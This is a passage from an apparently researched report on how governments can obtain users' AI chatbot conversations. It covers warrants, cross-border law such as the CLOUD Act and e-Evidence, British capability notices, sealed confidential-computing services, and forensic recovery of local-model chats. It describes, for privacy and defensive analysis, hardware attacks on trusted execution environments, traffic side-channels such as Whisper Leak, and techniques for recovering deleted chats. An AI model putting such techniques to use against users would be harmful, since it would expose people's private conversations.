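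Courts could probably handle warrant applications for the FBI's 7,413 searches, which come to about 20 a day. A harder problem is that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. The Biden administration opposed an earlier warrant proposal even though it made exceptions for imminent threats to life, searches with consent, and known signs of a cyberattack. But those exceptions cover many of the most urgent cases, and where they don't apply, the argument for requiring a judge's approval is strong, especially since *Chatrie* strengthened people's constitutional claim to the records they store with a company.

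A warrant rule would protect the reporter when an agent searched for her name, but the agencies could still collect and search the adviser's chats without a warrant.

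## Demands from other governments and across borders

The energy adviser's own government might want his chats too. Suppose he works at the German energy ministry, and Berlin prosecutors suspect that he took a bribe over a gas contract. He used ChatGPT to translate his letters to the seller. The prosecutors could easily order a German company to hand over its records, but OpenAI is an American company.

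Which states can get a user's conversations depends largely on where the company is established, who controls the data, where the user lives, and where the data is stored, though the last often matters least. A state can most easily enforce an order against a company that has staff or property on its territory. Where the user lives matters partly because it can determine which company serves the user. OpenAI serves most people through a US company, but it serves residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland through OpenAI Ireland Limited.

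### Why a server in Europe may not be out of American reach

In 2016 a US appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act did not require Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland, even though agents investigating a drugs case had a warrant. Congress settled the dispute in March 2018, while it was before the Supreme Court, by passing the *CLOUD Act*. The act requires a provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

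The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says that the law did not change the standards investigators must meet or extend US jurisdiction to any new companies. Both points are correct, but neither helps the adviser much if American prosecutors join the bribery case. They could serve a warrant on OpenAI's US company and argue that it controls the chats because its engineers in San Francisco can retrieve them. His contract with the Irish company would be a weak defense against that argument unless only the Irish company could retrieve the data.

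A foreign company with no American parent may also have to comply with a US order. Courts look at how far it has directed its business at the United States, for example by advertising to Americans or signing them up as customers. The French AI company Mistral could therefore face such an order if it sells its chatbot in the United States, although a court would decide based on the facts of the case.

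The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change an order that would make it break foreign law. The judge weighs the interests of both countries. A provider can use this process only if the customer is neither a "US person" nor a US resident and the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the United States. The EU has no such agreement. Talks began in 2019 but have stalled under the second Trump administration, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026). OpenAI could still argue that an order conflicts with European privacy law, but it would have to rely on older principles developed by the courts.

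All of this concerns criminal investigations. US intelligence agencies can use Section 702 against the adviser without a warrant.

### Asking the United States for a chat

Without an agreement or another exception, the Stored Communications Act bars US providers from disclosing the content of communications to a foreign government, such as Germany's, even if that government is investigating its own citizen for a local crime. Swire and Daskal call the Act a "blocking statute" for this reason.

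The traditional solution is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. German officials would send the request to the US Justice Department, which would ask an American judge for a warrant, collect the chats from OpenAI and send them to Berlin. The US probable-cause standard would protect the adviser, but the process can take many months. By then OpenAI might have deleted the chats, unless someone had asked it to preserve them.

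If a court held that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbot companies, the Act's bar on disclosure to foreign governments would no longer apply to them. OpenAI could then respond directly to German authorities if its own policy and other laws allowed it. The policy already permits direct disclosure "in some cases", if the demand is binding in the requesting country and consistent with US law and human-rights principles.

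CLOUD Act agreements let foreign governments get data faster. The first, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022. British authorities send an order through the Home Office directly to the American company, and no US official or judge has to approve it first. The order needs a "reasonable justification" based on credible facts, which may be less than probable cause. It must concern serious crime, be open to review by a judge or another independent authority, and not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States.

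The order must also name a person, account, device or other specific identifier. That should stop British authorities from using the agreement to ask OpenAI to identify everyone who typed a particular sentence, unless the sentence itself were accepted as an "identifier".

*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reports that Britain made 20,142 requests in the agreement's first two years. Most were for wiretaps, and only 37 were orders for stored data under a separate British law. The United States made 63 requests to British companies. The British government credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024, but the Justice Department did not say in its report how many of the requests produced anything useful.

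Salgado, who once ran Google's law-enforcement team, points out that governments cannot use treaties for wiretaps, so the agreement mainly gave Britain a new power and did little to reduce the backlog of treaty requests. The figures do not show whether any of the requests went to an AI company.

### The EU's e-Evidence rules

Since August 18, 2026, German prosecutors have had a quicker option under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The regulation applies in every EU country except Denmark. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that the provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide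 turnover. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and extend that by 30 days, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

A prosecutor can approve an order for basic subscriber data, but a judge has to approve one for content. Content orders are also limited to more serious offences, generally those with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

If an order seeks content, the issuing authority normally has to notify the country where the provider receives the order. That country can object to protect, for example, press freedom or a legal privilege. But the Regulation waives this notice if the crime took place in the issuing country and the suspect lives there. Both conditions apply to the adviser, so Irish officials would probably never see the German order for his chats. If he learned of the order, he could challenge it in a German court.

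The Regulation applies to online services that store or process data for their users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service, and lawyers disagree about how far that covers chatbots. Orrick lists AI chatbots as covered. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence package* excludes online software "where data storage is not an essential feature", without mentioning chatbots. Neither view binds a court. ChatGPT's saved history, file library and memories make storage look like a central feature, so the consumer service is probably covered. The argument against coverage is much stronger for a developer connection with zero data retention.

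In its published policy, OpenAI tells authorities outside Ireland to reach OpenAI Ireland through government channels, with some exceptions. The policy took effect in January 2026, before the Regulation applied. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, a valid order would override the policy. OpenAI could argue that US law forbids it to disclose the chats. A court in the issuing country would then weigh the conflict and could still uphold the order.

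The system is still starting up. Only 11 countries had passed the necessary national laws by late July, according to HaystackID's *The eight-hour clock starts today*. Heuking (2026) reported that 193 providers had registered in Germany by the first day, although the government had expected about 9,000. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, expects hundreds of thousands of orders a year. Even a small share of those would far exceed the 146 content requests OpenAI reported for the first half of 2026.

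### Britain's capability notices and the Apple case

The powers described so far let governments collect data that a company can already read. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also lets the government require a company to keep or build the ability to provide readable data. The home secretary does this by issuing a "technical capability notice", which a judicial commissioner, a senior judge, must approve. The company generally may not reveal that it has received one. Investigators still need a warrant or another authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

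The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing", so whether typing to a chatbot counts is less open to dispute under British law than under American law.

The best-known notice concerns Apple's online storage service, iCloud. Apple encrypts iCloud data by default but holds the keys, so it can provide readable data in response to a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read backups, photos or notes. Apple withdrew the option for new British users in February 2025, after the government served it with a notice. Computer Weekly obtained a tribunal document, based on "assumed facts", which indicated that the notice covered all iCloud users' data, including data without the extra protection. Press reports said the notice applied worldwide.

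The American government objected, and on August 19, 2025, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which other reports described as limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first legal challenge that October because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026.

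On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled on whether the British government could keep the existence of a notice to Apple secret. The judges confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. They found that official confirmation would give Britain's enemies little information that newspapers had not already published.

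The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple disputes whether the Act can be used to regulate a company's security features. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline by the day of the ruling.

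A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. That description is fair if the government wants only the access Apple had before it introduced the option. But a company that must preserve its old access can never offer customers storage that it cannot read. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection regulators, argues that notices requiring companies to be able to remove encryption "create systemic vulnerabilities", because criminals may find the same way in.

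Britain has little reason to issue such a notice for ordinary ChatGPT accounts, since OpenAI can already read the chats. A notice would matter more if a company adopted a design that prevented it from reading its users' chats. The Apple case also affects people who run models themselves. If a British user's local chat program saves its history to an iCloud backup, Apple can read that copy and hand it over under a warrant, even though no AI company received the prompts.

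The secrecy makes it hard to know whether an AI company has already received a notice. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the details with Congress. A smaller company with less political support might comply without disclosing the notice.

### China's rules and DeepSeek

China requires companies to collect some identifying information before any investigation begins. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a category that includes AI-generated text, require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number, which in China is registered to a named person. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to give technical help to the police and state-security agencies. These logs may show only who connected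 and when, so keeping them does not necessarily preserve the text of a chat.

China's rules for public generative-AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. If a provider finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must act against that user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. The rules also forbid providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing prompts that can identify a user, but that offers little protection from an agency with legal authority to demand them.

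China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty for organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. According to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*, a US diplomatic cable of November 23, 2026 claimed that Chinese companies must hand over data "without any effective appeal rights or due process". The cable contained talking points defending the CLOUD Act, so it is not a neutral source, and American companies can also receive secret orders. But a US company can challenge an order before an independent judge, as Yahoo did in 2008, while a Chinese company has no comparable prospect of defeating its security services in court.

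Regulators in several countries have examined DeepSeek, whose 2025 privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China:

- Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.
- South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts.
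- Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. She found that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data had protection in China equivalent to that in the EU.

The three regulators found that DeepSeek moved data unlawfully or without adequate safeguards, but none reported that a Chinese agency had read a user's chats. The concern is that an agency could do so without the user being able to find out or object.

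The risk comes from DeepSeek's servers, not from the downloadable weights, so it depends on where the model runs.

| Where the DeepSeek model runs | Who receives the prompt | Which governments can most easily demand it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek, in China | China |
| A US cloud company | The cloud company and any app built on it | The United States |
| A European host with no US business | The host and any app built on it | The host's own country, and other EU states through e-Evidence if the service is covered |
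| The user's own computer | No outside company | The country where the computer is |

An app that advertises a DeepSeek model may run it on its own servers or send each prompt to DeepSeek in China, so users have to check which it does.

If the reporter used DeepSeek's own app, a US warrant might produce nothing, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. But she would be giving a leaked US government document to a company that Chinese intelligence can compel to hand over data. American agencies could also try to hack the company's servers under Executive Order 12333.

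### Russia's storage and decryption rules

Russia has gone further than China in requiring companies to store the text of messages. Under laws that took full effect in 2018, registered internet communication services must keep the contents of users' messages for up to six months and records of those messages for a year. They must give both to the security services on request, along with whatever is needed to decrypt them. The legal definition covers services that receive or process users' electronic messages, so it could include a chatbot.

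In 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, arguing that complying would weaken encryption for everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia's storage and decryption rules violated the right to privacy. Russia had left the human-rights convention by then, so the ruling gives Russian users little practical help. Britain is still a party to the convention, and Apple's lawyers may well cite the case against the British notice. The British government can reply that its Act has safeguards that Russia's law lacks.

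### What a "sovereign" cloud protects against

Cloud companies have responded to worries about American law by selling "sovereign" services, which promise to keep customers' data under local control. Some mainly offer local storage, which does not prevent a CLOUD Act order if an American parent company can still retrieve the data. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, as PPC Land reported in *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft says it would challenge such a demand, which could delay or narrow it.

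The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make these distinctions explicit for sensitive government contracts. Propp describes four levels:

1. An EU company, which may be a subsidiary of an American one, stores the data in the EU.
2. The provider must also show that foreign governments cannot access the data or shut down the service.
3. No foreign country or company may control the provider.
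4. The provider's components must be free of foreign control too.

The Commission expects about 70% of public contracts to need only the first level. An American company's European subsidiary could largely meet that level while remaining subject to US orders, so a ministry that wanted to keep its staff's AI conversations from American prosecutors would need at least the second. The proposal could still change before final adoption, which Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) forecasts for late 2027. The US government opposes the proposal and, in the November cable, told its diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments by December 19.

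European-owned hosts can also receive orders from foreign governments. OVHcloud, a large French provider, acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data in a criminal case. Belgium, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad, much as the United States can. To be reasonably safe from an American order, the adviser would need a host with no American owner and little or no American business. That host would still have to comply with orders from the Berlin prosecutors who are investigating him.

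Some sovereign services let customers hold their own encryption keys. This protects stored files well, because the cloud company can hand over only encrypted data. Chatbot conversations are less protected, because the model normally has to process the prompt as readable text. Anyone who can inspect the server's memory at that moment could copy the conversation, and a government might try to compel the cloud company to do so.

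## Hosted models designed so that the provider cannot read the chats

A sovereign cloud still leaves the prompt readable in the server's memory while the model works on it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the server that the processor isolates from the operating system and the company's administrators. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the software managing the server never has, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). If this works, the company has no readable text to give a government, even while the model is answering.

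### One exchange with a sealed service

Suppose the reporter asks Meta AI about the abbreviations in the leaked document, using WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. This feature runs on a system whose design Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes in detail:

1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying her. It connects through another company's relay, so Meta does not see her IP address.
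2. A protected server creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. Its AMD processor signs a report that covers the public key, a random number the phone has just sent, and a digital fingerprint of the software the server has loaded. This signed report is the remote attestation.
3. The phone checks that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, that the random number matches, and that the software's fingerprint appears in a log kept by Cloudflare. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
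4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the server it has checked can decrypt it. The model then reads the prompt inside the protected hardware, which includes an NVIDIA graphics processor.
5. The server encrypts the answer, sends it back and discards the exchange. If she asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier messages again.

Meta also designed the system so that it cannot see the results of any safety classifiers run on a prompt. An investigator therefore could not get a flag on the reporter's chat from Meta. But Meta could not spot an alarming conversation and refer it to the police, as OpenAI did with Darren Zhou's.

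### Why the model needs readable text

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, which would avoid the need for protected hardware, but it is still far too slow for a chatbot. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a summary of the security firm NCC Group's audit of Google's service, judged the best methods "many orders of magnitude" short of the necessary efficiency. They also considered splitting the calculation among several companies so that none would see the prompt. Such techniques can handle simple tasks like producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

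A TEE slows a model very little by comparison. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that ran a model with about 32 billion parameters on a protected NVIDIA processor. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, the protection made responses less than 1% slower.

### How four services compare

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its devices. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. The system chooses a small group of servers for each request without knowing who the user is, so an attacker who controlled one server could not steer a particular user's prompts to it.

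Independent researchers can check some of this, but not easily. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) were the first to reverse-engineer the part of the system that runs on mobile devices. In their presentation, they complained that Apple's compiled programs are opaque and that outsiders cannot reproduce them from source code. A researcher can confirm that a server runs the published program, but still has to work out what the program does.

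In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that devices will still trust only software approved by Apple, and that the full set of protections will arrive gradually during the summer preview.

Google's Private AI Compute supports features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. In the version that NCC Group reviewed in 2025, the phone relied on a long-lived key held by Google instead of checking the server's attestation itself. A central Google system decided which servers could use that key. The auditors concluded that the design protected users well against rogue employees, but data could reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. A court order is addressed to the whole organisation, so this exception matters more for government access than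 for ordinary security.

In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. At launch, it published fingerprints of the server programs, which can show that a program has changed but not what it does.

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal. It encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and people with enough technical knowledge can check the code it runs. The design is meant to make users' data unreadable to the operator and to law enforcement (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). Of the four services, Confer is the closest substitute for ChatGPT, since the others mostly add AI to products people already use.

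| Service | What the server keeps | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Nothing from the request after it answers | Every production program, within 90 days, and some source code |
| Meta Private Processing | Nothing from the session after it ends | Programs, if Meta accepts the researcher as eligible; not the models or their standing instructions |
| Google Private AI Compute | Nothing from the session after it ends | Fingerprints of programs, and a summary of the audit |
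| Confer | Any saved conversations are encrypted with the user's key | Open-source code |

### What a warrant would obtain

A no-logs promise is much weaker than a design that prevents the provider from reading chats, even if the company means it. Apple points out that outsiders generally cannot verify such a promise, and that companies can break it by accident. An update might add a log that captures prompts, or engineers fixing a fault might record thousands of requests. A zero data retention agreement makes the promise contractual, but the government could still use a wiretap order to capture future prompts.

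An anonymising proxy passes the prompt to the AI company without the user's name or IP address, but the company still receives readable text. If the company keeps prompts, searching them for a phrase could find the reporter's, and what she wrote about her source might reveal who she is. The proxy's operator may also have connection records. Sealed services use relays for a similar purpose, but their relays carry only encrypted text.

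| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt in transit | What a warrant could obtain from the companies later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted chat | The AI company | Saved chats and account records |
| No-logs promise | The AI company | Account records; no text if the promise is true |
| Zero data retention | The AI company | Account records; normally no text |
| Anonymising proxy | The AI company, and possibly the proxy | Any text the AI company kept, without a name; any connection records the proxy kept |
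| Sealed service | Nobody outside the protected hardware, if the design works | Account records, any encrypted history, and any text the service sent elsewhere |

A sealed service sends text elsewhere when it searches the web. If Meta's model needs recent information, it writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Each query can contain up to 100 characters, and the model can send up to five per prompt. Meta does not link these queries to the user, and the user can turn web search off. But 100 characters can hold a distinctive phrase from the leaked document, and if Meta or the search company kept the query, it would show that somebody had asked about the document before publication.

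An agency could also search the reporter's phone. It holds the messages it resends to Meta's servers, at least while the conversation lasts, and with Confer it holds the key. An agency with a warrant for the phone might not need anything from the AI company.

### Flaws in the software and the hardware

Attestation proves only what the processor has measured. Before Meta launched Private Processing, the security company Trail of Bits audited it and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint of the software. An insider could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and the user's phone would still have received a valid attestation.

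Another flaw was that the attestation did not yet include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who once broke into a protected server and stole its keys could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. It fully resolved 16 of the issues, partly addressed four, and did not fix eight minor ones. These fixes are a good argument for outside audits, but Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A government might also order a company to do anything an insider could do secretly.

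Attackers can also go after the chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. Current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, and the attacks exploit this pattern:

- TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic between the processor and the memory, and works out secrets from the repetitions.
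- Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same physical location in memory, which lets the attacker get around the processor's separation of protected data from everything else.

A complete fix would require new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that, on Intel systems, TEE.fail extracted a key used to certify that a machine is genuine. Someone with that key could try to pass off an unprotected server as a protected one. The paper also describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, which extracted the secret used to derive the key that signs the processor's attestations.

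*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres better resist physical attacks because the attacker has to reach the machine. This offers less protection against a government, which might obtain a warrant for the building or order the company to let its technicians in. As further defences, Meta publishes a list of the processors it uses, and Apple keeps a ledger of its Google Cloud hardware, which should make a key stolen from some other machine useless. An agency that tampered with one server would also have trouble getting the reporter's prompts sent there, because the system that assigns requests cannot identify which ones are hers.

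These defences would not work if the chip maker helped the attacker. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who said that the manufacturer of a TEE holds keys and could be compelled to share access. Meta's design paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as "out of scope". Apple's Google Cloud version, by contrast, requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak user data, so a government would need help from both. No chip maker is publicly known to have given a government this kind of help, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, so the US government is in the best position to ask for it.

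### Orders to change the software

A government could instead order the AI company to weaken its software. The FBI tried something similar with Apple in 2016, when it had the locked iPhone of a man who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In February, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode repeatedly without the phone erasing its data. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

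Apple objected that the Act did not give courts this power and that the software would put the security of other iPhones at risk. In a separate drug case, a Brooklyn judge accepted Apple's reading of the Act. The government dropped the San Bernardino demand in March because a third party had helped it unlock the phone. No appeals court ruled on the question, so it is still unclear whether an American court could order an AI company to rewrite a service designed so that the company cannot read the chats.

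Such an order would yield less than the FBI wanted in 2016. The iPhone already contained the data, but a sealed server that deletes each exchange has no old prompts. If the reporter asked her question six weeks ago, changing the server's software now would not recover it. The agency could collect only what she wrote after the change.

Public software logs make a secret change harder. Apple would have to sign the altered software and enter its fingerprint in the log before any iPhone would send a prompt to servers running it. A gag order could stop Apple from explaining the entry, but the entry would still be public. However, routine updates also create entries, and Apple has up to 90 days to publish the software behind them. An agency might collect prompts for almost three months before researchers could examine the program, and they might then need more time to find the alteration. The change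 would also affect everyone whose requests reached those servers, which gives Apple a strong argument that an order requiring the change is too broad.

Google's design would have made a secret change easier in 2025. NCC Group explained that Google's central system could authorise a modified server that copied the user's data elsewhere. Only the relay that hides users' IP addresses would then make it harder to pick out one person.

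The app on the user's device may be the weakest point, because it handles the prompt before encrypting it and decides which servers to trust. An altered update could copy the prompt and still show the user every sign of a secure connection. Researchers can examine apps, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's, but they would struggle to find an update sent to only one person. A British capability notice could pose a similar threat, except that Parliament has expressly authorised the government to demand technical changes.

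### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Sealing the server does not by itself hide the size and timing of the encrypted packets. A relay keeps the reporter's IP address from the AI company, but her internet provider can still watch the traffic between her phone and the relay. The Whisper Leak experiment detected questions about money laundering from such patterns. It tested ordinary services, but its findings matter for sealed ones too.

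The results varied widely among the 28 models tested. On a measure of how well a classifier finds rare cases, the best attack scored almost 100% against Mistral Large but about 71% against Amazon's Nova Lite. For a topic that comes up once in about 10,000 conversations, only about one alert in 250 was projected to be correct for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, even if the observer accepted finding only 5% of the relevant conversations. Google sent that model's answers in large pieces, which probably made the attack less accurate.

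*Whisper Leak* also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that proved unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each fragment | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears less smoothly |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

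Even small reductions like these can matter, because false alarms quickly become a problem when the topic is rare. The researchers thought that random text probably reduced the attack below the level of a practical risk, at least with current techniques. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced their fixes by October 2025, but some other providers declined to act or never replied. The attack improved with more training data, and the researchers did not test long conversations, which might reveal more than a single answer.

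*Whisper Leak* also describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the total time a model takes to answer can show an observer which language it is translating into. For the energy adviser, the language might suggest which country he was writing to.

Microsoft warns that a government with access to an internet provider could use the technique to look for people discussing protests, banned material or journalism. It would not need the AI company's help. In the United States, packet sizes and timing look like non-content data, so investigators might argue that they can collect them without a wiretap order, even if they want to learn what someone asked. A user can reduce the risk by choosing a service that delivers the whole answer at once or by using a virtual private network (VPN), as Paganini suggests in *AI chat privacy at risk*. A VPN mixes the chatbot traffic with the user's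 other traffic, but the VPN company can then observe the same patterns and may itself receive a government demand for data.

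## What can be seized when the model runs on the user's own machine

A local model needs no connection to a server, so it produces no chatbot traffic for an internet provider to measure. If the reporter downloads an open-weight model and asks it about the leaked document on her own laptop, no AI company can preserve the chat, review it, refer it to the police or hand it over under a gag order. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues conclude in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* that the device becomes "the only meaningful evidence source".

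The agency also loses the ability to run a reverse search, which looks for a person by what they wrote. It could ask OpenAI to search the chats of more than a billion people for one sentence, but it can't search every laptop. Investigators have to suspect someone first, as they do now that Google has moved location records to users' phones. They usually can't search in secret either. Officers who take a laptop under a US warrant normally leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt, so the reporter would know about the search and could call a lawyer, although a judge can sometimes delay the notice.

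Her words are still on a machine that officers can carry away, and she may not know how many copies it holds.

### What examiners find on a computer

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, three common programs for running local models. He installed each on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered ten prompts, shut the system down and searched a copy of the disk.

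LM Studio saves each conversation as a readable file with the time and the name of the model, and Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all the answers. Ollama had kept the ten prompts typed into its command window but not the answers, and its history file omits prompts sent from another program. llama.cpp keeps no chat history. Murtuza recovered prompts that were part of the command that started the program, because the operating system keeps a list of recent commands, but he found none on the disk when the user started the program first and then chatted.

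For the reporter, the leaked document she attached may matter more than the chat. LM Studio copies uploaded files into its own folder and caches the text it extracts from them. Murtuza warns that these copies can outlast the original, so the reporter could delete the document and still have a readable version of it.

Deleting a chat works better in some programs than in others. In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) created data in several Windows programs, deleted half of it using each program's own menus, and then tried to recover the deleted half.

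| Program | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Records of deleted models recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Uploads not supported | 5 of 5 |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Not tested |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported | 0 of 5 |

Jan's deleted chats survived in a detailed activity log, and Chatbox's survived in automatic backups. The zeros don't show that deleted chats are gone, because Jeong and colleagues searched only for files that still existed and not in the disk's free space, where Murtuza expects deleted LM Studio chats to be highly recoverable. Both studies used versions from 2025, and an update can change what a program saves.

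Both also gave the examiner an unencrypted disk. Many current laptops and nearly all phones encrypt their storage, which makes these files unreadable until someone unlocks the device or finds the key. Encryption therefore matters more to the reporter than her choice of program. However, Windows often saves a recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account, and investigators can seek it from Microsoft with a warrant.

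### Memory, backups and download records

A running program leaves further traces in the device's working memory. Xu and colleagues studied ten Android apps that run models on the phone. One app, IRIS, stored no chats on disk, but the phone's working memory still held the text of the conversation, encoded as the numbers the model takes as input, and the intermediate values the model had computed from it. Pressing "new chat" deleted the app's record of where this data was but didn't erase the data.

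The ORISA tool recovered all of the text within the model's context window (the amount of conversation it can consider at once) and about a third of the older text. The app had to be still running when investigators seized the phone. A phone that has been switched off, or that has reused the memory, would yield much less.

ORISA can also load the recovered conversation into a working copy of the model, so that an investigator can ask it questions. Xu and colleagues consider the answers credible evidence. The recovered prompts are good evidence of what a user typed, but the model produces the new answers after the seizure and they may contain invented details, which a defence lawyer could easily point out.

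Backups can copy the chat to places outside the device. A folder that synchronises with a cloud service leaves a copy with the company, as an iCloud backup does, and investigators can seek that copy with a warrant. An external backup drive involves no company, but officers searching the user's home can take it.

Downloading a model also creates records. LM Studio stores the web address the model came from, and Jeong and colleagues found such records even after they had deleted the model. The website that supplied the model may also have logged the user's IP address. A record of downloading a popular general-purpose model shows only that the user uses local AI, but a record of downloading one altered for a particular crime would be more telling.

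Conversations with a hosted model can leave a copy on the user's device in addition to the one the provider holds. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that examiners could recover chat history from the computer even after it was deleted, and earlier work cited by Jeong and colleagues found traces of the ChatGPT app on Android phones and iPhones.

### Warrants, arrests and consent

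US officers ordinarily need a warrant, based on probable cause, to search the reporter's home for a laptop. They can usually take a phone from someone they arrest, but the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that they generally need a warrant to look through it. The Court reasoned that the traditional grounds for searching an arrested person's pockets, such as finding weapons, don't apply to data.

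The Constitution protects a local chat at least as clearly as a hosted one. The third-party doctrine doesn't apply, because the reporter didn't share her words with a third party. But a device warrant may expose much more than a warrant for a ChatGPT account. An examiner looking for one conversation will often copy the whole disk, including her notes, photographs and messages to other sources. Her protection then depends on how narrowly the judge wrote the warrant and how carefully the examiner follows it.

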